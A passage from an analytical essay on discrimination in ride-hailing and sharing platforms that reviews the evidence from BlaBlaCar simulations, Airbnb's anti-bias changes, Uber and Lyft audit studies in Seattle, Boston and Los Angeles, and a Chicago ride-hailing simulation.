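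The travel-agency experiment points more towards taste. If customers had simply underestimated women's ability, the gap should have narrowed as they talked to a competent agent. Kelley and colleagues found that the proportional loss of sales was about the same in longer conversations as in chats where the customer never replied. But the average chat lasted 22 minutes, which may be too short to change a belief held for years.

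### Unequal referrals without prejudice

A preference for one's own group can also harm people when it affects friendships, even if nobody discriminates at work. In *All Things Equal?*, Okafor (2020) modelled a job market with a majority and a minority that have equal ability and start with equal jobs and wages. Employers cannot see a worker's group, but they learn how good their current workers are and ask the good ones to pass a job offer to someone they know. Since able people tend to know other able people, referred jobs pay more than jobs on the open market.

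Workers in both groups are biased towards making friends in their own group. If w is a group's share of the workforce and ψ is the strength of its bias, Okafor sets the chance that a worker's contact belongs to the same group at

wψ / (wψ + (1 − w)(1 − ψ)).

A ψ of 0.5 means no bias, and a ψ of 1 means that people know only members of their own group. Suppose two-thirds of workers belong to the majority and ψ is two-thirds for everyone. Majority workers then have a same-group contact 80 per cent of the time, and minority workers 50 per cent of the time. The majority gets 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.7 of the referred offers. The minority gets 30 per cent, although it makes up a third of the workforce. It therefore earns less on average, even if no one at work is prejudiced.

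The result depends on what it means for two groups of different sizes to be equally biased. An older formula, which Okafor rejects, starts with the share of same-group ties that chance would produce and adds a fixed fraction of the remaining ties. If that fraction is 0.4, majority workers still have a same-group contact 80 per cent of the time, but minority workers now have one 60 per cent of the time. The majority then gets 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4, which is exactly two-thirds of the offers, and the inequality disappears. Okafor argues that the same bias should have more effect in a larger group because there are more people for it to act on. This assumption about friendships is plausible but would need testing in each setting.

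Okafor also applied the model to about 50 million referrals between American doctors from 2008 to 2012. Women made 19 per cent of the referrals and received about 15 per cent. Men referred patients to other men disproportionately often, while women showed no bias towards women. For women to receive a proportional share, female doctors would have had to send other women about 1.3 million of the 7.8 million referrals they made to men. The calculation assumes that differences in ability do not explain whom doctors choose.

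### From hiring to a short ride

The case for removing choice is strongest where an intermediary acts on prejudices they assume other people have. A taxi dispatcher who expects complaints can send a white driver to a white customer, and no one finds out whether the customer would have minded a driver of another race. When software assigns the nearest car, the match doesn't depend on such expectations, and drivers meet riders whom a dispatcher would have kept from them.

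Riders have less reason than students or job candidates to want to be matched with someone like themselves. A mentor or manager can affect a person's career for years, whereas many riders hardly speak to their driver. In this respect, a ride is more like a visit to one of the stores Leonard and Levine studied, where preferences for similar staff were weak. A shared language should also help less than in a shop, since the app already gives the driver the destination. Carpooling, where people may choose their companions, could be different.

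However, the fears about safety that Bar and Zussman found could matter more in ride-hailing than at a shop counter, because a rider is alone in a car with a stranger. Information about a driver's record might ease some of these fears. Gallen and Wasserman noted in 2022 that ride-hailing companies told riders about background checks instead of offering to match them by gender. Some apps have since added gender preferences.

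Becker's theory applies less well to ride-hailing because the app sets the fare, so a prejudiced rider cannot ask for a discount and a minority driver cannot offer one. If she takes the ride, the driver gets the same fare from her as from anyone else. She can still cancel, leave a smaller tip or give a low rating, but none of the studies of hiring and shopping shows how often people do so when they cannot choose whom they are matched with.

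Even the travel-agency study leaves that open. Its customers had not yet bought anything and could stop replying without losing anything. A rider who cancels has to wait for another car, so drivers should avoid many of the lost sales that the women at the travel agency suffered. The wait might also make prejudiced riders more likely to punish the driver afterwards, through a low rating or a small tip.

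Okafor's model applies only where people's contacts affect who gets work. Automatic assignment largely removes that influence, but Lyft's favourites feature could bring some of it back for scheduled trips. If minority drivers made up a third of all drivers, and riders chose favourites in the same pattern as the workers in Okafor's example, minority drivers would receive 30 per cent of the favourites.

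## What happens when a ride platform takes choice away?

BlaBlaCar lets people who are already driving between cities sell their empty seats. On the French service, drivers and passengers see each other's profiles and can choose whom to travel with. *The Price of Trust, Female Participation and Ethnic Sorting in P2P Markets* (Berasategui Mugica, 2026) estimates how much users would pay to travel with people of a given gender or ethnic group, then simulates what would happen if BlaBlaCar took away some of their choices. Hanrahan and colleagues' claim implies a comparison between a ride platform with choice and one without, and this study comes closer to that comparison than the studies of hiring and shopping do.

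### Two ways to book a seat

A BlaBlaCar profile gives the user's name, age and reviews, and usually a photo. Users without a photo get an avatar that shows their gender. The driver sets one price for all the seats in the car and chooses either automatic booking, where anyone who books gets a seat, or manual booking, where the driver can turn down passengers' requests.

Berasategui Mugica collected data on 94,945 trips between eight large French cities from October 2020 to March 2021, including trips on which no seats were sold. The data include profiles of all drivers and of the passengers who got a seat, but not the requests that drivers rejected.

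Berasategui Mugica inferred most users' gender and ethnic origin from an official French list of names. If a name was not on the list, Berasategui Mugica used the user's photo, or similar names when there was no photo. Users with names from northern, southern or central Europe counted as the ethnic majority and everyone else as the minority. Most of the minority had African or Middle Eastern origins. Fewer than 1 per cent of users could not be classified by any of these methods, and they were counted as minority. A check against the photos of 100 people in each group found error rates of no more than 3 per cent, except that 8 per cent of minority women had been assigned the wrong gender.

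This method suits a study of discrimination because BlaBlaCar's users also have to guess each other's origins from names and photos. But it puts a Senegalese passenger and a Moroccan driver in the same group, whether or not they see themselves that way.

Male minority drivers set off with 65 per cent of their seats empty, compared with 51 per cent for male majority drivers. The minority drivers also charged more, which may explain part of the difference. After adjusting for price, route, reviews and other features of the trip, Berasategui Mugica found that female majority passengers filled 5 percentage points fewer of the seats in a minority driver's car than in a majority driver's. Male majority passengers filled 4 points fewer, and male minority passengers filled 1.5 points more.

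### Telling refusal from avoidance

These gaps could come from passengers who avoid certain drivers or from drivers who reject certain passengers. Comparing the two booking modes helps separate these causes. On automatic trips, only passengers choose, so the mix of people in the car reflects their preferences, while on manual trips it also reflects the drivers' preferences. Suppose minority men fill ten of every 100 seats on automatic trips but only eight on similar manual trips. If they request both kinds of seat equally often, manual drivers must be turning away a fifth of them.

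Minority men might not ask equally often, though, because some may avoid manual drivers for fear of rejection. To deal with this, Berasategui Mugica used a figure from BlaBlaCar's managers, who said that drivers accepted about 91 to 92 per cent of requests in 2017. The model matched this figure under the assumption that passengers lost nothing when they were rejected. This assumption is plausible for trips between large cities, where a rejected passenger can take a train or find another car.

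A harder problem is that drivers choose their own booking mode. The model assumes that drivers of the same gender and ethnic group have the same average preferences in both modes. If the choosiest drivers prefer manual booking, as seems likely, the results will overstate how much a typical driver cares about who the rider is.

### What passengers and drivers prefer

Women would pay 7 per cent more on average for a female driver, according to the paper's introduction. The paper's detailed estimates imply about 5 per cent, and the statistical evidence that women differ from men in this preference is weak.

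The ethnic preferences are larger and clearer. Majority and minority passengers would both pay about 20 per cent more on average for a driver from their own group. Majority women had the strongest preference, and a minority driver put them off as much as a 24 per cent price rise. Minority men would pay 17 per cent more for a minority driver, and the estimates imply that majority men would pay about 10 per cent more for a majority driver.

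All drivers preferred women to men and majority passengers to minority ones. Majority drivers would accept a price 41 per cent lower to carry a woman. To carry a minority passenger, they wanted about 14 per cent more, and minority drivers wanted about 10 per cent more. The passengers' preferences show homophily, a preference for people like themselves, but the drivers' look more like the shared prejudice that Cowgill and Perkowski's recruiters expected from job candidates. A minority passenger therefore cannot fully escape drivers' prejudice by looking for a minority driver.

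In *Ride with Me*, Tjaden, Schwemmer and Khadjavi studied more than 17,000 rides on Europe's largest carpooling marketplace and also found ethnic discrimination, with much lower demand for drivers with Arab, Turkish or Persian names. Further analyses pointed to statistical discrimination, so better information about drivers might reduce it. Berasategui Mugica suggests that a shared language and culture make a trip easier to arrange and more pleasant. Both explanations make sense because BlaBlaCar trips average about 400 kilometres, so strangers spend hours in a car together.

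Women's preference for female drivers may have more to do with safety. In February 2021, campaigners in several French cities held demonstrations around a court hearing in a well-known sexual violence case. In the days before the hearing, the share of seats taken by majority women fell by about 3 percentage points on trips linked to those cities, but Berasategui Mugica found no such fall in cars driven by women. Other things may have changed in those cities that week, and Berasategui Mugica does not treat the result as proof of a cause.

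### Three simulated platforms

According to Rennes School of Business, researchers had already proposed that BlaBlaCar replace names and photos with user IDs and make booking automatic. Berasategui Mugica simulated both changes, first separately and then together. Compulsory automatic booking stops drivers from rejecting anyone, but passengers still see who is driving. Blind profiles hide the driver's gender and ethnic origin from passengers, but drivers can still see and reject passengers. With both changes, neither side can select the other.

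The table gives the percentage change in each group's surplus, meaning the value people get from the service beyond what it costs them. The model leaves out minority women because there were too few for reliable estimates.

| Group | Compulsory automatic booking | Blind driver profiles | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority women, driving | −6.0 | −2.6 | −8.8 |
| Majority men, driving | −5.5 | −0.9 | −6.5 |
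| Minority men, driving | −8.7 | +10.3 | +2.2 |
| Majority women, as passengers | −2.7 | −0.2 | −3.8 |
| Majority men, as passengers | −0.1 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Minority men, as passengers | +6.4 | +0.6 | +8.4 |

Compulsory automatic booking helps minority men as passengers because drivers can no longer reject them. These men send 3.6 per cent fewer requests because prices are higher, but they complete 15.5 per cent more trips. Majority women also pay the higher prices but gain little from guaranteed acceptance, since drivers rarely rejected them before.

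Prices rise because a driver who has to take everyone can only respond by charging everyone more. Suppose a majority driver wants 14 per cent extra to carry a minority passenger. A price rise of about 1.4 per cent would make up for this on average if one passenger in ten belongs to the minority, but it would take more than 4 per cent if three in ten do. In the simulation, majority women raised their prices by 1.7 per cent across all routes, and by 2.4 per cent on the 10 per cent of routes with the highest share of minority drivers, which also have more minority passengers.

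On those routes, the gain for minority men as passengers shrinks from 6.4 to 1.4 per cent. Berasategui Mugica writes that higher prices can cancel the gain completely in some markets. The averages don't show the gain disappearing, but it could on individual routes.

Blind profiles mainly help minority men who drive. Passengers who would have avoided them can no longer do so, and these drivers can raise their prices by 2.5 per cent. Majority women who drive lose the advantage of being many passengers' first choice, and cut their prices by 3.1 per cent. Passengers hardly notice the change. According to the paper's text, majority women lose the most among passengers, but its figures show a slightly larger loss for majority men.

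When BlaBlaCar makes both changes, women from the majority group lose the most, whether they drive or ride. On the routes with the most minority drivers, their surplus falls by 13.8 per cent as drivers and 8.2 per cent as passengers. Minority men who drive also lose 6 per cent on these routes, although they gain slightly across all routes. Minority men who ride still gain 6 per cent.

### Whose loss counts as harm?

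Surplus can fall for reasons other than harm from discrimination. If a driver dislikes minority passengers and has to carry one, the model counts the driver's displeasure as a loss, just as it counts a higher price. Minority drivers lose from automatic booking partly because they get the most minority passengers and they too would prefer majority ones. A woman who avoids male drivers because she fears assault loses something different when she can no longer avoid them, but the model does not distinguish losses by motive. Berasategui Mugica says that the paper does not judge whether users' motives are fair.

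For people whom others used to reject or avoid, the simulations are mostly evidence against the claim that removing choice makes discrimination worse. Minority passengers gain when drivers can't reject them, and minority drivers gain when passengers can't avoid them. The main exception is minority drivers on the routes where their share is highest, who lose when both changes happen together.

However, nobody in the model can cancel after booking, be rude to a passenger or take revenge with a low rating. The simulations therefore test whether bias returns through prices, but not whether it returns in the ways Hanrahan and colleagues had in mind.

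Berasategui Mugica analyzed 82,939 BlaBlaCar reviews, adjusting for each driver's earlier ratings. On automatic trips, passengers gave drivers from their own group about 0.03 to 0.04 of a star more than drivers from the other group. This is a little evidence that small rating gaps can exist even where passengers choose their drivers.

Minority passengers also gave majority drivers similar ratings whether or not the drivers could have rejected them. If drivers who had to accept everyone had treated minority passengers worse out of resentment, those drivers should have got lower ratings. But this is a weak test, because the most prejudiced drivers had probably chosen manual booking.

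### Would the same happen on Uber?

Berasategui Mugica compares blind profiles to Uber, and both changes together to an online taxi service for long journeys. Neither comparison is exact, because Uber's riders and drivers can still cancel once they see each other's names.

The biggest difference is that Uber sets the fare. A driver who would rather not carry minority riders cannot charge everyone more to make up for it, so minority riders should keep more of the benefit of automatic assignment. But if many drivers avoid a district, cars there could become scarce, and Uber's surge pricing may raise fares for the people who live there.

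Drivers who can't raise prices can also stop driving. The simulations don't account for this because they keep the number of drivers fixed. Berasategui Mugica warns that drivers who lose surplus might leave, which would reduce the number of seats and change the mix of drivers passengers can expect. Drivers leaving could matter more on Uber, where they have no control over price.

BlaBlaCar drivers are making the trip anyway and lose only some extra money if a seat stays empty. Many Uber drivers need the fares to earn a living, so they have a stronger reason to put up with riders they would not have chosen. Uber rides are also much shorter. Both differences suggest that preferences about who is in the car should affect behaviour less on Uber than on BlaBlaCar.

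Even on BlaBlaCar, the simulated effects on how many people travel are small. With both changes, majority women complete 1.2 per cent fewer trips as passengers, and 3 per cent fewer on the routes with the most minority drivers. But Uber launched without letting riders choose their drivers, so women who wanted that choice may never have signed up, in which case Uber's records would not show them leaving. Some apps have since added gender preferences, which restore part of that choice.

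The data also come from a winter when France had a night-time curfew and limits on travel for part of the period, and passengers had to wear masks. Berasategui Mugica collected data again a year later, when drivers offered more than twice as many trips. The share of manual bookings was almost the same, and small samples of users showed a similar mix of men and women and of ethnic groups. This makes it less likely that the pandemic distorted who used BlaBlaCar. The pandemic may still have affected users' preferences about sharing a car with strangers, which Berasategui Mugica did not estimate again.

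### What Airbnb learned by removing choices

Airbnb has taken away some of its hosts' choices. In *Racial Discrimination in the Sharing Economy* (2017), Edelman, Luca and Svirsky measured how hosts used those choices before the change. In July 2015, the researchers wrote to about 6,400 hosts in five American cities from 20 guest accounts that had no photos and differed only in name. Hosts said yes to about 50 per cent of guests with distinctively white names and 42 per cent of guests with distinctively Black names.

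Homophily, a preference for people like oneself, does not explain most of this gap. Black male hosts also accepted Black guests less often than white guests. Black women were the only hosts who favoured guests like themselves, and they favoured only other Black women. These results are uncertain because the sample of Black hosts was small. The gap was also about as large for whole homes as for rooms in the host's own home, where it should have been larger if hosts mainly disliked contact with Black guests. The names used for Black guests may also have suggested a lower social class, and the experiment could not separate the effect of class from that of race.

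Many hosts may not have discriminated. Among the 29 per cent with a recent review from a Black guest, Edelman and colleagues found no clear gap. They also estimated that a host who turned down a guest gave up about $65 to $100 in expected revenue, so some were apparently willing to lose money rather than accept a Black guest.

Guests who choose hosts behave more like BlaBlaCar's passengers. *Fighting bias with bias* (2023) reports that White, Asian and Black guests all preferred hosts of their own race, and that reviews from guests of the same race reduced the inequality in bookings.

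In *Discrimination Against Airbnb Guests*, Edelman, Luca and Svirsky recommended hiding guests' names, hiding their photos or making them less prominent, and letting more guests book instantly. Airbnb has since tried versions of all three.

In October 2018, Airbnb announced that hosts would no longer see a guest's photo before accepting a booking (Airbnb, 2020). Airbnb reported in 2022 that this closed about a fifth of the gap in successful bookings between guests perceived to be Black and those perceived to be white, or less than half a percentage point. The small effect is unsurprising because hosts could still see names, and names alone had produced the gap in the 2015 experiment.

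Instant Book goes further because guests who meet the host's conditions can book without the host's approval. As in BlaBlaCar's automatic mode, guests can still choose among hosts, but hosts can't pick among eligible guests. However, some hosts accept instant bookings only from guests with good reviews. Guests perceived to be Black have fewer reviews, so this rule can exclude more of them even though it doesn't mention race. Airbnb loosened the conditions in November 2022 and estimated that at least 5 million more people would be able to use the feature.

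Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) reports that guests perceived to be Black succeeded in 91.4 per cent of their booking attempts in 2021, compared with 94.1 per cent for guests perceived to be white. By 2023, the figures were 94.8 and 96.2 per cent, and the gap had fallen from 2.7 to 1.4 percentage points. Airbnb credits this partly to wider access to Instant Book and partly to other changes, such as making pending requests more prominent so that hosts answer more of them. It does not say how much each contributed.

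The improvement looks smaller if we count failed bookings instead of successful ones. In 2021, bookings were 46 per cent more likely to fail for guests perceived to be Black than for guests perceived to be white, and in 2023 they were still 37 per cent more likely to fail. Much of the narrowing in the gap came from failures becoming rarer for everyone.

These figures combine ordinary requests with instant bookings, which hosts cannot reject, so they also do not show that discrimination on Airbnb was already much lower in 2021 than in the 2015 experiment. If two-thirds of attempts had been instant bookings with no racial gap, an 8-point gap in the remaining third would have produced the overall gap of 2.7 points.

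Airbnb has tested hiding names only for guests from Oregon. In a two-year trial that began in January 2022, hosts saw only these guests' initials until they accepted the booking. Michigan Public (2022) traced the trial to a lawsuit by three Black women. The trial covered Oregon residents wherever they wanted to stay, according to Skift (2022), so hosts outside Oregon would still have seen most guests' first names. Airbnb gave no results from the trial in its 2024 update, published almost a year after the two-year period ended.

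## Do drivers refuse riders by race or gender after the app has paired them?

If automatic assignment only delays discrimination by drivers, cancellation rates should differ by riders' race or gender. Researchers test for this with audit studies, in which testers who use different names, or who differ mainly in race or gender, request similar rides and record how drivers treat them.

In *Racial and Gender Discrimination in Transportation Network Companies* (2016), Ge, Knittel and colleagues ran audits in Seattle and Boston covering nearly 1,500 rides. They wanted to know whether the apps had ended taxi drivers' practice of refusing to stop for some riders, or whether drivers now refused them through the app instead.

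### Longer waits in Seattle

Eight students rode set routes around Seattle on weekday evenings in August and September 2015. Four were Black and four were white, with two men and two women in each group. They used Lyft and UberX, Uber's standard service, with their names and photos on their accounts. They also ordered taxis through the Flywheel app, which did not show drivers a photo.

On UberX, Black students waited an average of 316 seconds for the car after a driver had accepted, compared with 240 seconds for white students. Ge and colleagues estimated the gap at 29 to 35 per cent, depending on which other factors they adjusted for. On Lyft, both groups waited an average of 284 seconds. Drivers on both apps took 16 to 28 per cent longer to accept a Black student's request, a difference of only a few seconds.

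The longer waits appeared on Uber, even though Lyft drivers saw the rider's name and photo before accepting and Uber drivers did not. Ge and colleagues suggest that a prejudiced Lyft driver could decline immediately, which sent the request to someone else, whereas an Uber driver had to accept, see the name and then cancel. In online forums, some Uber drivers recommended doing this. But the researchers could not check this explanation, because the Seattle students had no clear instructions to record cancellations.

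They also considered an explanation that involves no refusal. Uber drivers who were not expecting a Black passenger may have taken longer to spot the student at the kerb, while Lyft drivers had a photo to go by.

The taxi results suggest that how drivers receive requests affects whether they discriminate. In 36 street hails downtown, taxi drivers passed Black students far more often than white ones. Taxi drivers who took requests through Flywheel reached both groups equally fast, in about seven and a half minutes. But the drivers who signed up for Flywheel may have been less prejudiced than the rest, or prejudiced drivers may have kept to the street, where they could choose riders more easily.

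### Two names for one rider in Boston

Ge and colleagues changed the design for Boston to compare each student's requests under different names. They recruited eight students whom drivers could take for either Black or white. Seven of them carried two phones, one with accounts under a name such as Darnell or Keisha and the other with accounts under a name such as Brad or Anne. The students made 911 of a planned 1,000 ride requests between November 2015 and March 2016. The experiment ended early after Uber closed accounts with invented names.

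Uber drivers cancelled 10.1 per cent of requests under Black-sounding names and 4.9 per cent under white-sounding names. For men, the rates were 11.2 and 4.5 per cent, and for women 8.4 and 5.4 per cent. Lyft drivers cancelled slightly less often under Black-sounding names, at 6.0 per cent compared with 7.7 per cent under white-sounding names. Ge and colleagues had expected no gap on Lyft because a driver there could ignore a request without the students requesting rides seeing it.

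Some drivers accepted a ride and then stayed where they were or drove the other way. The students gave up on these drivers after 20 minutes and counted the ride as a cancellation, as happened in nine of the 66 cancellations in Boston. Drivers have a reason to leave the cancelling to the rider, since both companies penalise drivers for their own cancellations but not for a rider's.

The doubling on Uber is a rough estimate. If the students used each kind of name for about half of their 451 UberX requests, drivers cancelled about 23 times on Black-sounding names and 11 times on white-sounding ones. The margin of error for the 5.2-percentage-point gap runs from almost zero to about 10 points. The students may also have missed some cancellations, because a driver who cancelled quickly might never have appeared on the rider's screen.

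Almost all the extra cancellations for men with Black-sounding names came from pickups in less densely populated areas, where such a name raised a man's chance of a cancellation by about 16 percentage points. The working paper's abstract describes these men as more than three times as likely to face a cancellation in these areas, while its conclusion gives the figure as more than four times. NBER's *Potential Biases of Ride-Sharing Drivers* (2017), a summary by the research organisation that issued the paper, gives it as nearly four times and uses the country or suburbs as examples of such areas. But the paper's low-density areas include anywhere with fewer than 12,800 people per square mile, which covers many ordinary city neighbourhoods. The pattern is also based on subgroups of a small sample, so it needs a larger test.

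Uber drivers were also about 10 percentage points more likely to cancel on a rider waiting at a public transport stop, twice the effect of a Black-sounding name. Ge and colleagues suspect that drivers expected these riders to be poor or to want short trips, which would be a form of statistical discrimination.

### Longer routes for women, and equal ratings

Drivers in Boston took women about 5 per cent farther than men on the same trips. Some women reported that chatty drivers took very long routes, with a few going through the same junction several times. Other drivers started the trip before the woman had got in or ended it after she had left. Ge and colleagues attributed this to a mix of profiteering and flirting, and recommended fixed fares to remove the profit. But they found no such pattern in Seattle, where women's UberX routes were if anything slightly shorter than men's.

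Drivers in both cities gave Black and white riders very similar star ratings. This does not show that drivers were unprejudiced, because a driver who cancels never rates the rider. Ge and colleagues warned that if Uber hid riders' names, drivers who would have cancelled might instead drive Black riders and give them low ratings, which would displace discrimination from cancellations to ratings. A year later, Hanrahan and colleagues made a similar claim about both riders and drivers.

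The abstract of the journal version, *Racial discrimination in transportation network companies* (Ge, Knittel and colleagues, 2020), describes only an audit in Boston, with nearly 1,000 rides. It again reports a doubled cancellation rate on Uber and no effect on Lyft, and adds that the cancellations did not lead to measurably longer waits. It does not mention the longer waits in Seattle, the low-density areas or the detours for women. The Boston cancellation result is the most reliable of the findings because the same riders used two names.

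### Taxis, Uber and Lyft in Los Angeles

For *Ridehail Revolution* (2018), Anne Brown sent 18 students from the University of California, Los Angeles, back and forth between two places about two miles apart. One was in Culver City, where most residents are white, and the other was on the border between a mostly Black neighbourhood and a mostly Hispanic one. The students, who were Black, white, Asian or Hispanic, used their own names, wore plain clothes and had good rider ratings. Between October and December 2017 they requested 1,704 rides from Uber, Lyft and taxi companies.

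The students ordered taxis by phone, because taxis could not pick up passengers on the street at either place. Brown had planned to use a taxi app, but the students tried it 32 times and never got a car.

The table gives the main results. The cancellation rates are simple averages, while the gaps and extra waits are adjusted for rush hour and taxi company. The extra waits come from *The Equalizer*, Brown's own summary of the research in Transfers Magazine.

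| | Taxi | Uber | Lyft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 434 | 624 | 646 |
| Cancellation rate, Black riders | 26% | 6% | 7% |
| Cancellation rate, white riders | 14% | 2% | 3% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 11 | 4 | 4 (may be chance) |
| Average wait, all riders | 24.3 min | 6.1 min | 5.5 min |
| Extra wait for Black riders | 10 min 30 s | 52 s | 1 min 4 s |

*Spatial, Social and Data Gaps in On-Demand Mobility Services* (2023) gives the gap in cancellations between Black and white riders as 73 per cent for taxis and 4 per cent for Uber and Lyft, but the first figure is a relative difference and the second is in percentage points. Black riders were 73 per cent more likely than white riders to have a taxi cancelled, which is equivalent to the 11-point gap in the table. The correct comparison is 11 percentage points for taxis with 4 for Uber and Lyft.

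Uber drivers were about three times as likely to cancel on a Black rider as on a white one, while the ratio for taxis was less than two. The Uber ratio could easily have come out differently, because it is based on roughly ten cancellations on Black riders and five on white riders. After a cancellation, the apps found a new driver in 18 seconds on average. Only four of about 1,270 Uber and Lyft requests ended without a ride, compared with almost one in five taxi requests.

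After these adjustments, Brown found no meaningful gap on any service between men and women, or between white riders and Asian or Hispanic riders. BlaBlaCar drivers' strong preference for women does not seem to carry over to two-mile trips. Brown also found no difference in the length of men's and women's routes.

The driver's race made no detectable difference to how the driver treated Black riders, though the sample may have been too small to detect one. This result does not fit homophily, the tendency to favor people like oneself, but resembles what Edelman and colleagues found among male Airbnb hosts.

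### What the taxi comparison measures

Brown's taxi figures cover more than drivers' refusals. A taxi request also counted as cancelled if the dispatcher did not answer, no cars were available or, by far the most common reason, no taxi came within an hour. Drivers refused students face to face only four times. One drove away as a Black man walked towards the car, and another drove off without picking up a Hispanic woman. The other two demanded cash in advance from Black men, and one of them explained that passengers had cheated him at the same stop before.

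So in most cases the driver had never seen the rider. The dispatcher may have guessed a student's race from their name or voice, but Brown could not tell whether dispatchers or drivers caused the gap.

Taxi dispatchers who take bookings by phone also assign drivers to riders, so we can't attribute the smaller gap on Uber and Lyft in the Los Angeles audit to the loss of choice. Brown points to other differences. The apps charge a card automatically, so drivers needn't worry about riders leaving without paying. Drivers can see a rider's rating before they accept, so they have something other than race to judge by. Riders can also report a bad driver easily, whereas one student who complained to a taxi company felt that it didn't care.

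The street hails in Seattle better show what happens when drivers choose passengers by sight. Roughly four in five taxis there drove past a Black passenger. At that rate, if each driver decides independently, three in a row will drive past about half the time. Neither audit of Uber and Lyft found a gap close to this large.

### How much time does a cancellation cost?

The extra wait from cancellations can be estimated with a simple formula:

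extra wait = extra chance of cancellation × minutes lost per cancellation.

Suppose an ordinary cancellation delays a rider by three minutes, and a driver who accepts but never comes delays them by 20. If the two occur in the same proportions as in Boston, with 57 ordinary cancellations and nine drivers who never came, the average delay is (57 × 3 + 9 × 20) / 66, or about 5.3 minutes. With Boston's cancellation gap of 5.2 percentage points, a rider with a Black-sounding name waits 0.052 × 5.3 = 0.28 minutes longer on average, or about 17 seconds.

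An audit the size of Boston's could easily miss a delay of 17 seconds, because waits for an Uber there typically differed from the average by more than two minutes. Ge and colleagues' main analysis of waits also excluded trips on which an earlier driver had cancelled, so it could not have detected this delay. The simple averages included those trips and also show no extra wait for Black-sounding names.

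By the same formula, cancellations in Los Angeles should have added about 13 seconds to a Black rider's wait for an Uber, given Brown's 4-point gap in cancellations and the same 5.3 minutes per cancellation. The actual difference in waits was 52 seconds. For cancellations alone to produce that, each would have had to add about 22 minutes, which is implausible when the app usually found another driver within seconds.

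Chance may account for much of the difference, because Brown's estimate of the Uber gap, with its margin of error, ranges from 11 seconds to a minute and a half. Otherwise, something besides cancellations was delaying Black riders. Drivers may have been slower to set off after seeing the rider's name, or have had trouble finding the rider, as Ge and colleagues suspected in Seattle. Lyft drivers may also have declined requests after seeing the rider's photo, leaving them to drivers farther away, but Uber didn't show drivers a photo.

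Brown expected drivers to discriminate as soon as they learned who the rider was. On Lyft, where drivers saw a name before accepting, they should have taken longer to accept Black riders but cancelled on them no more often. Black riders did wait longer for a Lyft driver to accept, but only by seven seconds, and they also waited four seconds longer on Uber, where drivers could not yet see a name. The cancellation gap on Lyft was about as large as on Uber, although the Lyft gap may be due to chance. The timing gives only moderate support to the idea that bias appears at whichever stage reveals the rider's identity, and the Boston results support it better.

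### Simulating a whole city

An audit compares riders at the same places, so it can't show whether Black riders wait longer because of where they live. *Ride-hailing technology mitigates effects of driver racial discrimination* (Cobb, Mohan and colleagues, 2024) simulates ride-hailing across Chicago with and without prejudiced drivers to address this. The researchers chose Chicago partly because the city publishes detailed records of ride-hailing trips.

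*Equity Effects of Rare Events on Transportation Network Company and Transit Riders* (Nock, Harper and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier version of the model, which replays a day of recorded trips in eight-second steps. Each trip becomes a rider who appears at a certain time and place and waits for a car. The records don't give riders' race, so the model estimates which end of the trip is the rider's home and assigns a race at random, weighted by the racial makeup of that district. If neither end seems to be home, it uses the racial makeup of the whole city.

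Simulated drivers start work when too many riders are waiting, and stop when they have earned enough or business is slow. The software looks for a match within five kilometres, then within ten. When several matches are possible, it chooses based on the distance, how long the rider has waited and how much the driver has earned. A prejudiced driver rejects any rider from the group he is biased against. The software never offers him that rider again, and offers him a different rider in the next step.

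Cobb and colleagues then estimated that such drivers would have to make up more than 3 per cent of drivers to produce the cancellation gaps found in the audits, where rates were up to twice as high for Black riders. Carnegie Mellon University's *Ride-Hailing Apps Mitigate Impact of Racial Discrimination*, a news release about the study, gives the figure as "at least 3%".

A small gap in cancellations could come from a few drivers who always refuse Black riders or from many who sometimes do, so it makes sense to treat the gap as a minimum for the share of drivers who discriminate. If these drivers cancel on every Black rider they are paired with, the gap roughly equals their share of all drivers. The Boston gap of 5.2 percentage points would then mean that about one driver in 20 discriminates. If they cancel only half the time, the share would be about one in ten.

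Even so, prejudiced drivers added less than a minute to Black riders' average wait, about a tenth of the gap for taxis. Cobb and colleagues say the delay is small because the apps quickly find another driver after a cancellation and give priority to riders who have waited a long time. If 3 per cent of drivers refused all Black riders, the chance of a Black rider being paired with two of them in a row would be 0.03 × 0.03, or about one in 1,100, so prejudice would have to be much more common to leave anyone without a ride.

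The simulation may understate the harm refusals do to riders. In the version that Nock and colleagues describe, a prejudiced driver rejects the rider immediately, rather than accepting the ride and then sitting still for 20 minutes, as some drivers did in Boston. The model also starts from recorded trips, so it leaves out people who gave up on getting a ride.

### Waiting longer because of where you live

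Even when no driver in the simulation discriminated, Black riders waited about 50 per cent longer than white riders because of residential segregation. Nock and colleagues report that Black people make up 86 per cent of the population on average in Chicago's majority-Black districts, compared with 10 per cent in the other districts. Black residents live mainly on the South Side, farther from the busy downtown, and fewer drivers are nearby when they request a ride. Carnegie Mellon University's release links this pattern partly to redlining, the historical practice of denying loans to people in Black neighbourhoods.

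For example, if a white rider waits four minutes on average, a Black rider waits six when no driver is prejudiced. Drivers' refusals add the 17 seconds from the cancellation example, making the Black rider's wait about six minutes and 17 seconds. In this example, where people live adds two minutes, about seven times as much delay as drivers' refusals.

Cobb and colleagues estimate that if Black riders in Chicago waited no longer than white ones, the time they saved would be worth $4.2 million to $7 million a year. Unlike the harm Hanrahan and colleagues describe, this delay can occur even if no driver or rider cares about race. An app that sends the nearest car will make Black riders wait longer wherever cars tend to be scarce in Black neighbourhoods, and most of the delay would remain even with stricter rules against cancelling.

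The size of the gap depends on the model's assumptions about drivers. In the 2023 version, idle drivers head for the closest of the five districts with the most pickups at that hour. The model exaggerates the gap if many real drivers live on the South Side and wait near home. If many avoid the South Side because of who lives there, the model omits some discrimination and attributes the result to geography alone. Because it assigns race by district, the model also can't show whether Black and white riders from the same street wait equally long.

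Results may differ in other cities. Hughes and MacKenzie, cited by Ge and colleagues, found that expected waits for an UberX in the Seattle area were shorter in neighbourhoods with lower incomes and more minority residents. In Los Angeles, Brown found no difference in Uber or Lyft waits between the two test sites, but they were only two miles apart. Brown also analysed 6.3 million Lyft trips from 2016, which reached neighbourhoods that were home to 99.8 per cent of the county's population. Lyft users in mostly Black neighbourhoods took more trips each than users in mixed neighbourhoods with similar incomes and car ownership. The trip data show that Lyft served these neighbourhoods, but not how long people there waited.

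### Names, testers and repeated refusals

As in the Airbnb experiment, the names in Boston may have suggested class as well as race. Some drivers may also have read three of the four Black-sounding names for men, Hakim, Kareem and Rasheed, as Muslim, so prejudice against Muslims could explain part of the larger gap for men. This would still be discrimination, but it would make the result a poorer guide to how drivers treat Black men with names like Michael.

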